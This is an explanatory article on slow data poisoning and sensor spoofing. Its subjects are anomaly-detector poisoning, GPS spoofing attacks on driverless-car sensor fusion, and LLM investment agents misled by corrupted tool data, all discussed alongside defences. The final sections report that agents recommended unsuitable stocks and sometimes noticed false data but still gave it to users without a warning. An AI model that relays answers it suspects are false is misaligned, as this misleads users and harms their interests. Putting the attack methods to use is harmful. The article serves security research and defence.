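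In the one-week test, the researchers used real Abilene traffic from August 2004 and simulated a flood on each of the network's 144 flows in every five-minute period. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. After a week in which junk raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. A hypothetical attacker who knew the traffic on every link in advance could raise this to 38% with the same amount of junk. An attacker needed a sudden traffic increase of roughly 18% to make the detector miss half of the floods.

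The slow version spread the increase over several weeks. Before each retraining, the detector discarded any period it had flagged as abnormal. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week it missed more than 70% after three weeks, and at 2% a week it missed more than half after ten weeks.

Discarding flagged data did little to stop this. In the three slower attacks, including one that grew 1% a week, the detector discarded only about 5% of the junk. In the fastest attack, it discarded a larger share at first, but that share fell to about 5% within a month because the detector had already learned from the junk it had let through.

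Three weeks of 5% growth add up to at most about 16%, not much less than the 18% needed in a single week. The slow attacker therefore gains mainly by avoiding a sudden jump. The comparison is approximate, because the multi-week tests used simulated traffic with no long-term trend. Real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack. On a real network, an operator might easily mistake 5% growth for ordinary growth in use.

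### Replacing the variance with a median

The original detector is easy to poison because it measures variation by squaring deviations, which gives extreme values a lot of influence. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the standard deviation is about 1.6. Changing the 5 to 100 raises it to about 44. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the list's median, is 1 in both cases. An attacker has to corrupt about half of the data to move this measure arbitrarily far.

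Rubinstein and colleagues built a second detector, called ANTIDOTE, that looks for the patterns with the largest median absolute deviation and uses medians to set its alarm threshold. Without poisoning, it performed almost as well as the original. In the one-week attacks, it missed about half as many floods as the original at any given volume of junk.

The difference was larger over several weeks. With growth of 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE still missed fewer than 20% of the floods after ten weeks. With growth of 5% or 15%, the share it missed peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because the junk had become unusual enough that ANTIDOTE discarded most of it before retraining. The slower attacks kept improving gradually, though they seemed to level off.

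These results may make ANTIDOTE look better than it is, because the researchers designed the most sophisticated junk traffic to fool the original detector. Nelson notes that the best attack against ANTIDOTE is unknown. A crude attack that added a constant amount of junk at random times worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against the original. It shifted roughly half of the measurements, and a median is little help in telling which half is genuine. But it did much less damage than the better-informed attacks did to the original detector.

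### How fast an attacker can move a running mean

For a simpler detector, researchers can calculate exactly how much poisoning an attacker needs. This detector represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of past points, then updates the average to include it. The attacker does best by placing each false point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack they want the detector to eventually accept. Each false point moves the average, and therefore the accepted region, toward that attack.

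If the detector keeps all its data, each new point has less influence than the last. Starting from $n$ points, the first false point moves the average by $1/(n+1)$ of a radius, the next by $1/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ false points, the total movement in radii is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

To move the average by $d$ radii, the attacker therefore needs at least

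$$i \ge n\,(e^d - 1)$$

accepted points. With 1,000 starting points and a distance of three radii, this is about 19,000. Nelson and Joseph proved in 2006 that the cost grows exponentially. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, gave another proof and then asked what happens when the detector forgets old data.

If each new point replaces an old one, the detector holds $n$ points throughout, so the influence of a new point never shrinks. In the simplest rule, the detector removes a copy of the current average. Each false point then moves the average by $1/n$ of a radius, so $D_i = i/n$ and moving it three radii takes 3,000 points. A Kalman filter with a fixed gain of $1/n$ shifts by the same amount if each false reading lies one radius ahead of the prediction. If the detector removes a random point instead, the result is the same on average, because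 a random point's expected position is the current average.

Another common rule removes the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov treat this as essentially equivalent to removing the average, but a direct calculation shows that it lets the attacker move faster. The oldest point lies behind the average, so removing it also moves the average forward. Once false points have filled the window, the average lags $n/2$ points behind the newest point. The newest point can be at most one radius ahead of the average, so the average advances about one radius for every $n/2$ points, or two radii for every $n$ points.

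| Distance to move (radii) | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | If it removes the average or a random point | If it removes the oldest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 200 | 180 | 170 |
| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,090 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

(The figures are rounded, assume 1,000 starting points and, for the random and oldest rules, describe the average case.)

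A detector can also remove the stored point nearest to the new one, since the two should nearly cancel out. There is no exact formula for this rule, so Kloft and Laskov simulated it with 100 stored points and 500 false ones. The attacker placed each false point as far forward as possible while keeping a chosen stored point as its nearest neighbour. Progress was still linear. In two dimensions it was about as slow as against a detector that keeps everything. With many dimensions it was faster than under the rule that removes the average, because even the nearest stored point is then usually far away.

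Kloft and Laskov also tested this last rule on real web requests, with 250 stored points and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. According to the journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, the attacker had to replace only 2% to 35% of the stored points before the detector accepted the attack.

In a related test with 1,000 stored points, the average had to move only 0.06 to 0.18 radii for the detector to accept each kind of attack. At such short distances, keeping all the data hardly helps. To move the average 0.18 radii, the attacker needs 200 points instead of 180 (see the table). The exponential growth in required points gives strong protection only when the attack looks very different from normal data.

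### When most of the data are genuine

The calculations so far assume that every new point comes from the attacker. In practice, genuine points also arrive and pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov analysed this for the rule that removes the average. If a fraction $\nu$ of new points is false and the detector accepts all the genuine ones, the expected movement is

$$E(D_i) = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

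The part in brackets approaches one as time passes, so the movement can never exceed $\nu/(1-\nu)$ on average. At that distance, the genuine points pull the average back as much as the false ones push it forward. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the average by about 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25. To reach three radii, the attacker would need to supply three quarters of the data. The limit doesn't depend on $n$, so a longer memory delays the attack without reducing its final effect.

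However, as the accepted region moves, some genuine points fall outside it. The detector then stops learning from them, which weakens their pull on the average. A gate has the same problem when it begins to reject accurate readings after a walk-off. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor how often the detector rejects genuine data. If this exceeds a chosen rate $\alpha$, the detector returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning for a while. The limit on the average movement then becomes

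$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 5% false data and a maximum rejection rate of 0.5%, this is about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts every genuine point.

Simulations with real web requests matched the theory closely. For the web attack that looked least like normal traffic, the formula predicted that an attacker would need to supply 15.2% of the data. The attempt succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. For the attack closest to normal traffic, the prediction was 5.5%, and the attempt succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. Kloft and Laskov point out that such shares could be very hard to supply on a busy website. Supplying them might be easy on a quiet one.

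This protection works only if the defender can reliably estimate how often the detector rejects genuine data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to make that estimate, and only then retraining the detector on it.

### Resisting an attacker and following real change

The exponential limit applies to all accepted data, even if it is genuine. If normal behaviour shifts by three radii, a detector that started with 1,000 points and keeps everything needs at least 19,000 more to follow it. That takes more than four months at 1,000 points a week, and the detector may reject much of the genuine data in the meantime. A detector that removes the average could follow the same change in three weeks, but an attacker who supplied all the data could move it just as quickly.

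Changing the length of the memory therefore can't solve the problem, because a longer memory slows both poisoning and the detector's adjustment to real change. Limiting the attacker's share of the data is more useful, because a real change usually affects most of the data. If normal behaviour shifts by half a radius and the detector accepts the new points, the average moves about 95% of the way after $3n$ of them. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can't move the average by more than about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts, provided the detector keeps accepting genuine points.

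Another option is to keep a copy of the original model and never retrain it. A cumulative test against this fixed copy could reveal a slow shift that looks harmless from week to week. It would also flag real change, so someone would still have to find the cause.

Defenders can also test how each new item affects the system before adding it to the training data. Nelson tried this with SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns which words suggest spam. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, which the user correctly marks as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam. When these emails made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the strongest version of the attack made the filter misjudge 96% of legitimate mail.

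The defence trained small filters with and without each new email and rejected the email if it made the results noticeably worse. This caught all the attack emails. It was much less effective against emails designed to block one particular future message, because they had little effect on other mail. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, it removed only about a quarter of them. A slow attack could probably exploit the same weakness by keeping the effect of each item small. Nelson also warns that the defence may reject correctly labelled examples of a new type of spam because they look different from earlier spam, which would slow the filter's response to real change.

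### Retraining on the most unusual samples

Unlike the running-mean detector, which learns only from data that already look normal, some malware detectors learn from the data that look most unusual. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system in which a classifier labels programs as harmful or harmless, and a drift detector picks out the programs that differ most from the classifier's training data. Human analysts inspect these programs, up to 500 in most of the experiments, and the system then retrains on them.

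The attacker adds a fixed set of inconspicuous features to harmless programs and submits the programs to a public file-sharing service from which the defender collects samples. The attacker can't give these programs false labels, because the analysts check the labels. If the classifier learns to associate the features with harmless software, the attacker can later add them to malware. The attacker can add features but not remove any, because the changes must not break the program.

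Slow poisoning usually relies on data that looks ordinary, as when a running-mean detector accepts a false point. Here the poisoned programs have to look unusual, or the system won't retrain on them. The later malware, however, has to look ordinary enough to avoid inspection. Yang and colleagues found that changes that fool the classifier don't always work well against the drift detector, so testing the classifier alone can overstate the danger.

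The experiments tested only one round of retraining, and the attacker supplied every added sample, so they don't measure how much an attacker could achieve by adding a few samples in each of many rounds. A series of unremarkable samples, like those that move a running mean, would probably have little effect on this system because the drift detector would rarely select them.

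## Driverless cars whose combined sensors follow the false one

A sensor that the adversary can't influence would expose most of the deceptions in the earlier cases, but it doesn't always protect a driverless car. These cars combine GPS with other sensors to work out where they are. In 2020, Shen and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only the GPS can sometimes make a car's software reject the sensor that is right. They tested the localisation software in Apollo, the self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, which was already running a robotaxi service.

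### Why engineers trusted the combination

A driverless car must locate itself to within centimetres to stay in its lane. Besides GPS, it carries a LiDAR, which measures the distance to surrounding objects with laser pulses. Software called a LiDAR locator finds the car's position by matching these measurements to a detailed map. Inertial sensors measure the car's acceleration and rotation. In Apollo, a Kalman filter predicts the position from the inertial sensors 200 times a second and corrects it with five LiDAR positions and one GPS position per second.

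Each source makes up for weaknesses in the others. Buildings reflect GPS signals, rain and fog disturb the LiDAR, and inertial sensors drift. Combining them also seemed to be a practical defence against GPS spoofing, because the filter's gate, a chi-squared test for outliers, catches large GPS errors, and five LiDAR readings correct any smaller error before the next GPS reading arrives.

A localisation error is dangerous even if the car detects every obstacle. In Apollo, the perception software detects obstacles, but only the localisation software determines whether the car is in its lane. If the position estimate drifts to the right, the car steers left to compensate, much as the White Rose's crew did.

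Shen and colleagues first looked for the most damage GPS spoofing could do. They replayed a four-minute recorded drive and searched for the most harmful false position at each step, in ten-second windows. In 71% of the windows, even this attack moved the car's estimated position by less than 50 centimetres. An attacker needs about 90 centimetres to push a car off a local road and 2.4 metres to put it in the oncoming lane. But in 14% of the windows, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, the largest error was 7.6 centimetres.

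### How the false GPS takes over

If a false GPS reading lies a distance $d$ from the prediction, it moves the estimate by $K_G d$, where $K_G$ is the filter's gain for GPS. Each accurate LiDAR reading then removes a fraction $K_L$ of the error. Over one second, an error $e$ therefore becomes roughly

$$(e + K_G d)(1-K_L)^5$$

A simplified filter that tracks only the car's sideways position shows how much this depends on the LiDAR locator. The position wanders with a variance of 1 square centimetre between LiDAR readings, and the GPS has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The attacker places the first false reading as far away as the outlier test allows at its usual threshold of 3.841.

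| | LiDAR locator confident | LiDAR locator unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the LiDAR position | 1.4 cm | 20 cm |
| Gain for GPS | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Largest false step that passes the test | 4.4 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Resulting movement of the estimate | 0.9 cm | 4.2 cm |
| Error left after five LiDAR readings | 0.03 cm | 3.9 cm |

While the LiDAR locator's uncertainty is low, its readings remove almost all of the attacker's accumulated error every second. At high uncertainty, the readings still pass the outlier test but get so little weight that most of the error remains, reaching 17 centimetres after five seconds.

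The filter may not recover even if the locator's confidence rises again. The locator's readings would then count heavily, but they would also have to lie close to the prediction to pass the test. With the estimate 17 centimetres off, an accurate LiDAR reading scores at least 29 and fails. GPS is then the only position source the filter accepts, and the attacker can move the estimate as far as they like.

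Apollo's filter also estimates the car's speed. Each false reading it accepts changes that estimate, so the next prediction moves further in the false direction by itself. This probably helps explain why the errors in Apollo grew exponentially, while those in the simplified filter grow by a few centimetres per second.

Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They confirmed from their logs that Apollo's filter treated the LiDAR readings as outliers in the later part of the affected windows. They also compared four possible causes and found that the odds of a take-over were about 21 times as high when the filter was relatively uncertain at the start, and about 12 times as high when the LiDAR locator was. Both kinds of uncertainty come from ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching, which explains why no take-over occurred in the noise-free drive.

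### Probing for a weak moment

An attacker in a following car can't see how uncertain the filter is. In FusionRipper, an attack designed by Shen and colleagues, the attacker infers this from how the victim's car moves. In the first stage, the attacker shifts the GPS position sideways by a small, constant amount. The LiDAR usually cancels the effect. If the car drifts noticeably towards a lane line, the filter is probably giving GPS more weight than usual, so the attacker starts the second stage, increasing the shift by a constant factor with each reading.

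The table gives the results on the Apollo recording, where each attack had up to two minutes. An attack counts as a success if it moved the estimate far enough to put the car off the road or in the oncoming lane.

| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Constant shift only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Growing shift only | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| Random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

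A growing shift usually fails if it starts at the wrong moment, because the filter rejects the false readings before they gain any weight.

Across six recorded drives, the attack succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to force the car off the road and 91.3% of attempts to put it in the oncoming lane. It took less than 30 seconds on average. These figures use the best settings for each drive, which the researchers found by trying many combinations on that drive. A real attacker would have to choose settings beforehand, perhaps after tests on cars of the same model. When the researchers chose settings on four drives and tried them on a fifth, the success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%.

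Five of the six drives came from a Korean dataset that lacked the map the LiDAR locator needs. For those drives, the researchers gave the filter the car's true position in place of each LiDAR reading, which should have made the attack harder.

A recording also can't show how the car would respond to the attack, so Shen and colleagues added the effect of Apollo's steering to one recording. The success rates fell only slightly, to 97.0% and 93.9%. In a simulator with the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one attack and a stop sign in another.

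The researchers never broadcast false GPS signals to a moving driverless car. They assumed that an attacker could follow the target car, measure its position to within centimetres and control the position its receiver reported. With position errors of about 17 centimetres, three times the expected level, the attack still succeeded in 84.3% and 74.2% of attempts.

It is less clear how many cars have this weakness. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one available to the researchers. They also tested two filters designed for general robotics, but these were so unstable that random false positions pushed the car off the road in more than 95% of attempts. Other companies may use similar filters, but they don't publish them.

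### Acceleration and high speed

The 2020 study found almost no link between the inertial readings and the take-over effect. But Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, tested a wider range of movements and found that a car is easier to deceive when it accelerates or cruises at high speed.

The filter gives GPS more weight when a car accelerates hard. A small error in the car's estimated orientation then produces a larger error in its estimated speed, which makes the filter's prediction of its movement less certain. In simulations without sensor noise, this weight rose with acceleration, and the same false GPS shift moved the estimate further. Turning at a steady speed made little difference. According to the project page for *The Ghost Navigator*, the filter gives GPS less weight when the car is stationary or braking.

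An attacker can therefore decide when to strike by watching how the car moves, without first probing for a vulnerable moment. Cars accelerate from a standstill on almost every trip. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared this approach with FusionRipper on recorded data, adding errors to the false signals.

| | Timed by the car's motion | FusionRipper |
|---|---|---|
| Success, off the road | 82.0% | 59.5% |
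| Success, into the oncoming lane | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Average time, off the road | 16.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Average time, into the oncoming lane | 21.8 s | 24.5 s |

The new attack was also more predictable. It never took longer than 32 seconds, while FusionRipper sometimes needed nearly 80. But the comparison covered only three periods of acceleration and three of cruising on one map, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. FusionRipper also did worse in this comparison than in the 2020 test that used tripled position errors.

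The team then tested a real vehicle running Apollo on a closed road, at 1 to 4 metres per second. The attack made it hit the kerb both on a straight road and in a turn. For legal reasons, the researchers inserted the false GPS positions in software instead of transmitting signals. The vehicle could reach only 4.5 metres per second, so the finding about high-speed cruising is based on recordings and simulations.

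### A false velocity for the car ahead

A driverless car also has to track the vehicles around it, and an attacker can take control of its estimates of their movements too. The software draws a box around each object it detects in a camera image, then matches the boxes to existing tracks. Each track has its own Kalman filter, which estimates the object's position and velocity and predicts where its box will be in the next image.

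The tracker has rules that keep occasional detection errors from affecting the car. In a typical setup with 30 images per second, the tracker starts a new track only after detecting an object in 6 images, and keeps an existing track for 60 images without a match. An attacker who only makes another car undetectable therefore has to succeed in about 60 images in a row.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a much faster method called tracker hijacking. A specially designed patch on the back of a car makes the detector miss the car's true bounding box and report a false one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the predicted one enough for the tracker to match them. The tracker's filter then treats the shift as sideways movement and gives the track a false velocity.

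When the patch stops working, the detector locates the car correctly again, but the track has already moved away. If the two no longer overlap enough, the tracker treats the car as a new object and does not track it for 6 images, or 0.2 seconds. The old track can continue at its false velocity for up to 2 seconds. Similarly, a radar can coast at a false speed after the jammer switches off.

The attack needed two to three altered images on average, and three were enough in nearly 100% of cases. A single image worked in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much noise the filter was set to allow for. Attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most about 25% of the time unless they lasted for the full 60 images.

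The two possible effects are not equally dangerous. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels less than 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so briefly hiding the car ahead would cause a crash only if the gap was already small or the attack was repeated. A parked car that seems to pull out for 2 seconds could more easily trigger an emergency stop. The researchers digitally altered 20 video clips they had selected as suitable, whereas a printed patch would also have to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

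In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn that fooling one component doesn't necessarily endanger the vehicle. The error must persist after the car combines its sensor data, and then change how the car drives. But later stages can also make an error worse. Tracking can turn intermittent false detections into a continuous false object, and software that predicts other vehicles' movements can turn a distant false object into an apparent collision.

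Adding a second sensor to the detector helps only if the attacker can't make the false evidence fit both. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. Placing false LiDAR points without regard to the camera image rarely worked, succeeding less than 1% of the time against some systems. The researchers then placed the points in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. A single camera image doesn't directly show how far away an object is, so the false points were consistent with the image. All eight detection systems they tested, including some that used only LiDAR, were vulnerable. When they repeated the attack over many images in a simulator, it also misled Apollo's tracking and driving.

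### Lane markings as an independent fix

The most thoroughly tested defence against FusionRipper compares the estimated position with the lane markings detected by the car's camera. Many ordinary cars already use lane detection to help drivers stay in lane. Driverless cars generally don't use it for localisation, because it gives the position within a lane but not on the map. An attack on the localisation filter therefore doesn't affect lane detection, which makes it a useful check. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, also found that LiDAR locators depend very little on lane markings.

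Their system calculates the car's distance from the centre of the lane twice, once from the localisation filter and the map and once from the camera. In normal driving the two distances differed by less than 0.6 metres, so the detector applies a cumulative test with an allowance of 0.6 metres. It detected all 562 attacks on four recorded drives before the car touched a lane line, and gave no false alarms. The researchers chose its settings on the same drives, but the detector did equally well on a separate 25-kilometre night drive with simulated attacks.

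A defence designed for drones did much worse. It predicts the vehicle's movement from its control commands and compares the result with the GPS position. On the recorded car drives, it was only slightly better than guessing. On one road with many turns, the predicted position was off by more than a metre after one second.

Once the car detects an attack, it still has to stop safely without knowing exactly where it is. If it brakes but keeps steering by the false estimate, it may leave its lane before it stops. On one of the highway drives, more than 75% of attacks succeeded this way even though the detector had caught them. The proposed system steers by a combination of the camera and the localisation filter, and gives less weight to whichever shows the larger deviation from the lane centre. This also limits the damage if the attacker has deceived the camera instead. With this method, the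 car stopped within its lane in every recorded attack.

The team also tested the system on a car-sized vehicle in a parking lot, at up to 4 metres per second. The system stopped the vehicle close to the centre of a marked lane, whereas a researcher had to stop it by remote control when the system was not used. The test was easier than real driving because the lane position came from the map and the unaltered localisation data, and the camera was not used.

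Shen, Luo and colleagues calculated that an attacker who knew the detector's settings and had precise control of the estimate could move the car up to 0.7 metres without triggering an alarm, roughly enough to touch the lane line. If the attacker could also wait for an unusually large camera error, the limit rose to 1.29 metres, just below the 1.3 metres that counted as a successful attack on local roads.

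The check doesn't work at intersections and other places without lane markings. An attacker can't easily exploit this, because the weak moments that FusionRipper needs are hard to predict. Of 1,813 attack attempts in the recordings, only 15 succeeded in such places.

LiDAR is less suitable as the trusted source. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest comparing the GPS and LiDAR positions directly, which would reveal a disagreement before the filter hides it. But *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) describes practical attacks that mislead LiDAR localisation with false laser signals. A car that automatically trusted LiDAR over GPS would be open to these attacks instead.

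*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes a broader check of whether the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions matches the camera and vehicle sensor data. The check could reveal a false turn, but a slow sideways drift within a lane would probably be harder to detect because it barely changes the apparent manoeuvre.

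### What companies have done

There is little public evidence that companies have adopted defenses. UC Irvine's *Security Vulnerability in Self Driving Cars Unveils Achilles Heel of Sensor Fusion* (2020) reports that the FusionRipper team contacted 29 companies developing or testing driverless cars. Seventeen replied that they were investigating, and one of them was working on a fix. A few companies said they already had some protection against GPS spoofing, which the researchers expected to make the attack harder but not impossible.

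Five months later, the technology news site Synced (2021) published a summary with the same figures for investigations and fixes. It also recommended that companies keep safety drivers in their cars for now. In 2023, Shen, Luo and colleagues wrote that driverless cars still didn't use lane detection for localisation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that Apollo had kept the same fusion software from version 2.0 to 10.0. Companies may have added checks without making them public.

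## Language-model advisers fed corrupted tool data

A language-model agent that looks up a stock's risk rating usually has no gate like the one in a driverless car's filter, so a single false rating can change its advice immediately. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in agents that recommend investments. A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, added an eighth model and tested several repairs.

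### The same conversations with clean and false data

Wu and colleagues used 23-turn conversations with ten investors from a public dataset. In every turn, the agent reads the investor's message, looks up market data and news, and recommends a few of ten well-known stocks. Each stock has a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). Five of the investors had described themselves as cautious, so the agent should not recommend them any stock scored above 2. The other five were moderate, with a limit of 3.

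The researchers ran every conversation twice with each of seven models, from the small Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One run used clean tool data and the other used altered data. The investor's messages were identical in both runs, whatever the agent recommended, so any difference in the advice came from the data or from random variation in the model.

The researchers combined four changes to the data. They inverted the risk scores, so a stock with score $r$ appeared with score $6 - r$. Tesla's score went from 5 to 1, and Procter & Gamble's from 1 to 5. The researchers also adjusted the figures for volatility, past losses and expected returns to match the false scores, and added news headlines that described risky stocks as safe. Finally, they added a very risky fund with the lowest possible risk score, though the fund hardly affected the results.

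One cautious investor had debts and wanted a steady income. With clean data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil, which all have a risk score of 1 or 2. With altered data, it recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, which all have a true risk score of 4. Both times it followed the sensible rule of choosing stocks with a displayed score of 2 or less.

### Good quality scores for unsuitable advice

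The seven models already recommended at least one unsuitable stock in 46% to 78% of turns with clean data. With altered data, the range rose to 65% to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 78% to 93%.

The clean rate is high partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from and a turn counts toward it if it includes even one unsuitable stock. Six of the ten investors also raised the rate by choosing riskier stocks in their early turns than their stated profiles allowed, because the agents took those choices into account.

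The effect of the false data is easier to see in the first turn, before any of this had happened. With clean data, Claude recommended only suitable stocks to nine of the ten investors. With altered data, it recommended at least one unsuitable stock to all ten. Across all seven models, 69 of the 70 conversations with altered data included an unsuitable recommendation in the first turn. In the remaining one, GPT-5.2 recommended three suitable stocks to a cautious investor despite the stocks' false scores.

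Claude had the highest rate of unsuitable advice and Qwen2.5-7B the lowest. Wu and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are more vulnerable. The difference may also be partly because Claude recommended more stocks, about 3.5 per turn compared with about 1.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, which gave it more chances to include an unsuitable one.

The usual measure of recommendation quality missed the problem. It adds up experts' grades for the recommended stocks and gives less weight to those further down the list. If $g_k$ is the grade of the stock in position $k$, the score is

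$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_k \frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

where $G$ is the highest sum possible. The grades are the same for every investor, and risky stocks often have grades as good as safe ones. Claude's average score was 0.744 with clean data and 0.723 with altered data. A company that monitored only this score would have seen almost no change. When the researchers gave unsuitable stocks no credit, the models kept only 51% to 74% of their clean scores.

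### Current data and memory

Between turns, the agent kept only a short memory of the investor's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, and of its own latest recommendations. False data could affect the advice directly, or indirectly by changing the memory that the agent read in later turns.

To separate the two effects, Wu and colleagues gave Claude altered data together with the memory from its clean session, and then clean data with the memory from its altered session. They also measured drift, meaning how far the recommendations in a turn differed from those in the clean session:

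$$D = 0.7\,\tau + 0.3\,J$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much the order of the stocks differs between the two lists, and $J$ is the share of stocks that appear in only one of them. Drift ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for completely different ones.

| Tool data | Memory | Turns with an unsuitable stock | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 78.3% | 0.174 between two clean runs |
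| Clean | From the altered session | 83.0% | 0.186 |
| Altered | From the clean session | 94.8% | 0.314 |
| Altered | From the altered session | 92.6% | 0.384 |

Altered data with a clean memory led to unsuitable advice about as often as the full attack did, so most of the harm came from the data the agent had just read. The paper also attributes 49% of the full drift to memory alone, but two clean runs already differed by 0.174 because of random variation, and altered memory raised that difference only to 0.186.

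Memory did matter in some conversations. In one, the agent took its own risky recommendations as a sign that the investor accepted more risk. By the third turn it had raised the investor's recorded risk tolerance from low to moderate, while the clean session still had it as low. In the twelfth turn, the investor chose Tesla. The clean session then moved to moderate and the altered one to high. (An attacker who plants false memories directly might have more influence than this.)

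### Small alterations, and whether slowness matters

An operator with a trusted list of risk scores could easily detect inverted scores. Wu and colleagues tested a monitor that raises an alarm if any score differs from its listed value by more than one point, and it flagged every altered turn. They then changed the scores by at most one point, which is too little to trigger the alarm. They also made smaller changes to the other market figures and left out the false headlines and the added fund.

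These small alterations still produced 61% of the full drift in tests with Claude. The table compares them with the full attack and with false headlines alone. Severity is the average number of points by which the riskiest recommended stock exceeded the investor's limit.

| Alteration | Average drift | Turns with an unsuitable stock | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 between two clean runs | 78.3% | 1.38 |
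| Headlines only | 0.176 | 78.7% | 1.36 |
| Scores changed by at most one point | 0.233 | 93.9% | 1.55 |
| Full attack | 0.384 | 92.6% | 1.65 |

The 61% figure doesn't allow for random variation. If we subtract the drift between two clean runs from both figures, the small alterations account for only about 28% of the full effect. But they also account for 61% of the increase in severity, a measure closer to the actual harm, and they led to unsuitable advice about as often as the full attack. The small alterations probably work so well because the agent applies a strict cutoff. For a cautious investor, a stock with a true score of 3 becomes acceptable once its score is altered to 2.

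The headlines alone had no clear effect. The paper reports their drift of 0.176 as significant, but its test compares the drift with zero, and two clean runs differed from each other by almost as much.

None of these attacks was gradual. The researchers altered the data from the first turn and kept the alterations constant, and the harm appeared immediately. A gate forces an attacker to make small changes, but these advisers accepted a change in Tesla's risk score from the highest value to the lowest in a single turn, so an attacker would gain nothing by making the change gradually.

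Slowness could matter again if the operator adds a monitor, depending on what the monitor compares. One that checks scores against a trusted list detects a two-point deviation however slowly it builds up. Wu and colleagues also tested a monitor that compares each score with the previous turn's. It caught none of the constant alterations, because the false scores stayed the same from turn to turn. If such a monitor were already running when an attack began, it would detect a sudden inversion. But with a tolerance of one point, it would miss an attacker who lowered Tesla's score by one point per turn, reaching the minimum after four turns.

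The agent itself might also notice a change if it could see earlier data. This experiment couldn't test that, because the agent's memory didn't include old risk scores.

Language models resist some false data, which suggests that their training gives them a rough gate against implausible data. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with altered results from web searches and other tools. When the search results contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it 68% of the time. They repeated invented names and implausible numbers 37% of the time, and unrelated answers, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 13% of the time.

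This resistance was weaker for calculations. The models adopted 36% of program results that were wrong by a factor of up to two, and 25% of those that were wrong by a larger factor, up to about a hundred. They were also more likely to accept false search results about facts that change quickly, much as a Kalman filter's gate widens when its prediction is uncertain. An attacker might therefore benefit from small steps when the agent has a rough idea of the right answer, but Yang and colleagues did not test a sequence of growing errors.

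### Noticing false data and using it anyway

In the first version of the study, Wu and colleagues searched the agents' reasoning in 1,563 altered turns for phrases such as "suspicious" or "data seems off" and found no case in which an agent questioned the reliability of the tool data. When agents cited a risk score that the researchers had changed, they gave the false value 80% of the time. Their trust is not surprising, because they had instructions to base their advice on tool data, a practice that normally helps prevent invented facts.

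According to one published abstract of *Sell Me This Stock*, none of the eight models pushed back in any of the 1,840 altered turns. According to another abstract of the same version, Claude made rare detections, but they didn't change its recommendations. The count of zero is slightly too simple, because in about 5 of its 230 turns Claude noticed that the scores seemed to be reversed, though it then continued because of the false volatility figures. Claude also often described Tesla's false score of 1 as the "highest risk", reversing the scale to fit what it knew about the company.

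Yang and colleagues also found that some agents questioned a false result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. On questions that models had answered correctly without a search, plausible false results changed the answer 56% of the time. For example, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without a search, but several named a monkey called Albert II after reading false search results. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rate was still 33% to 40%.

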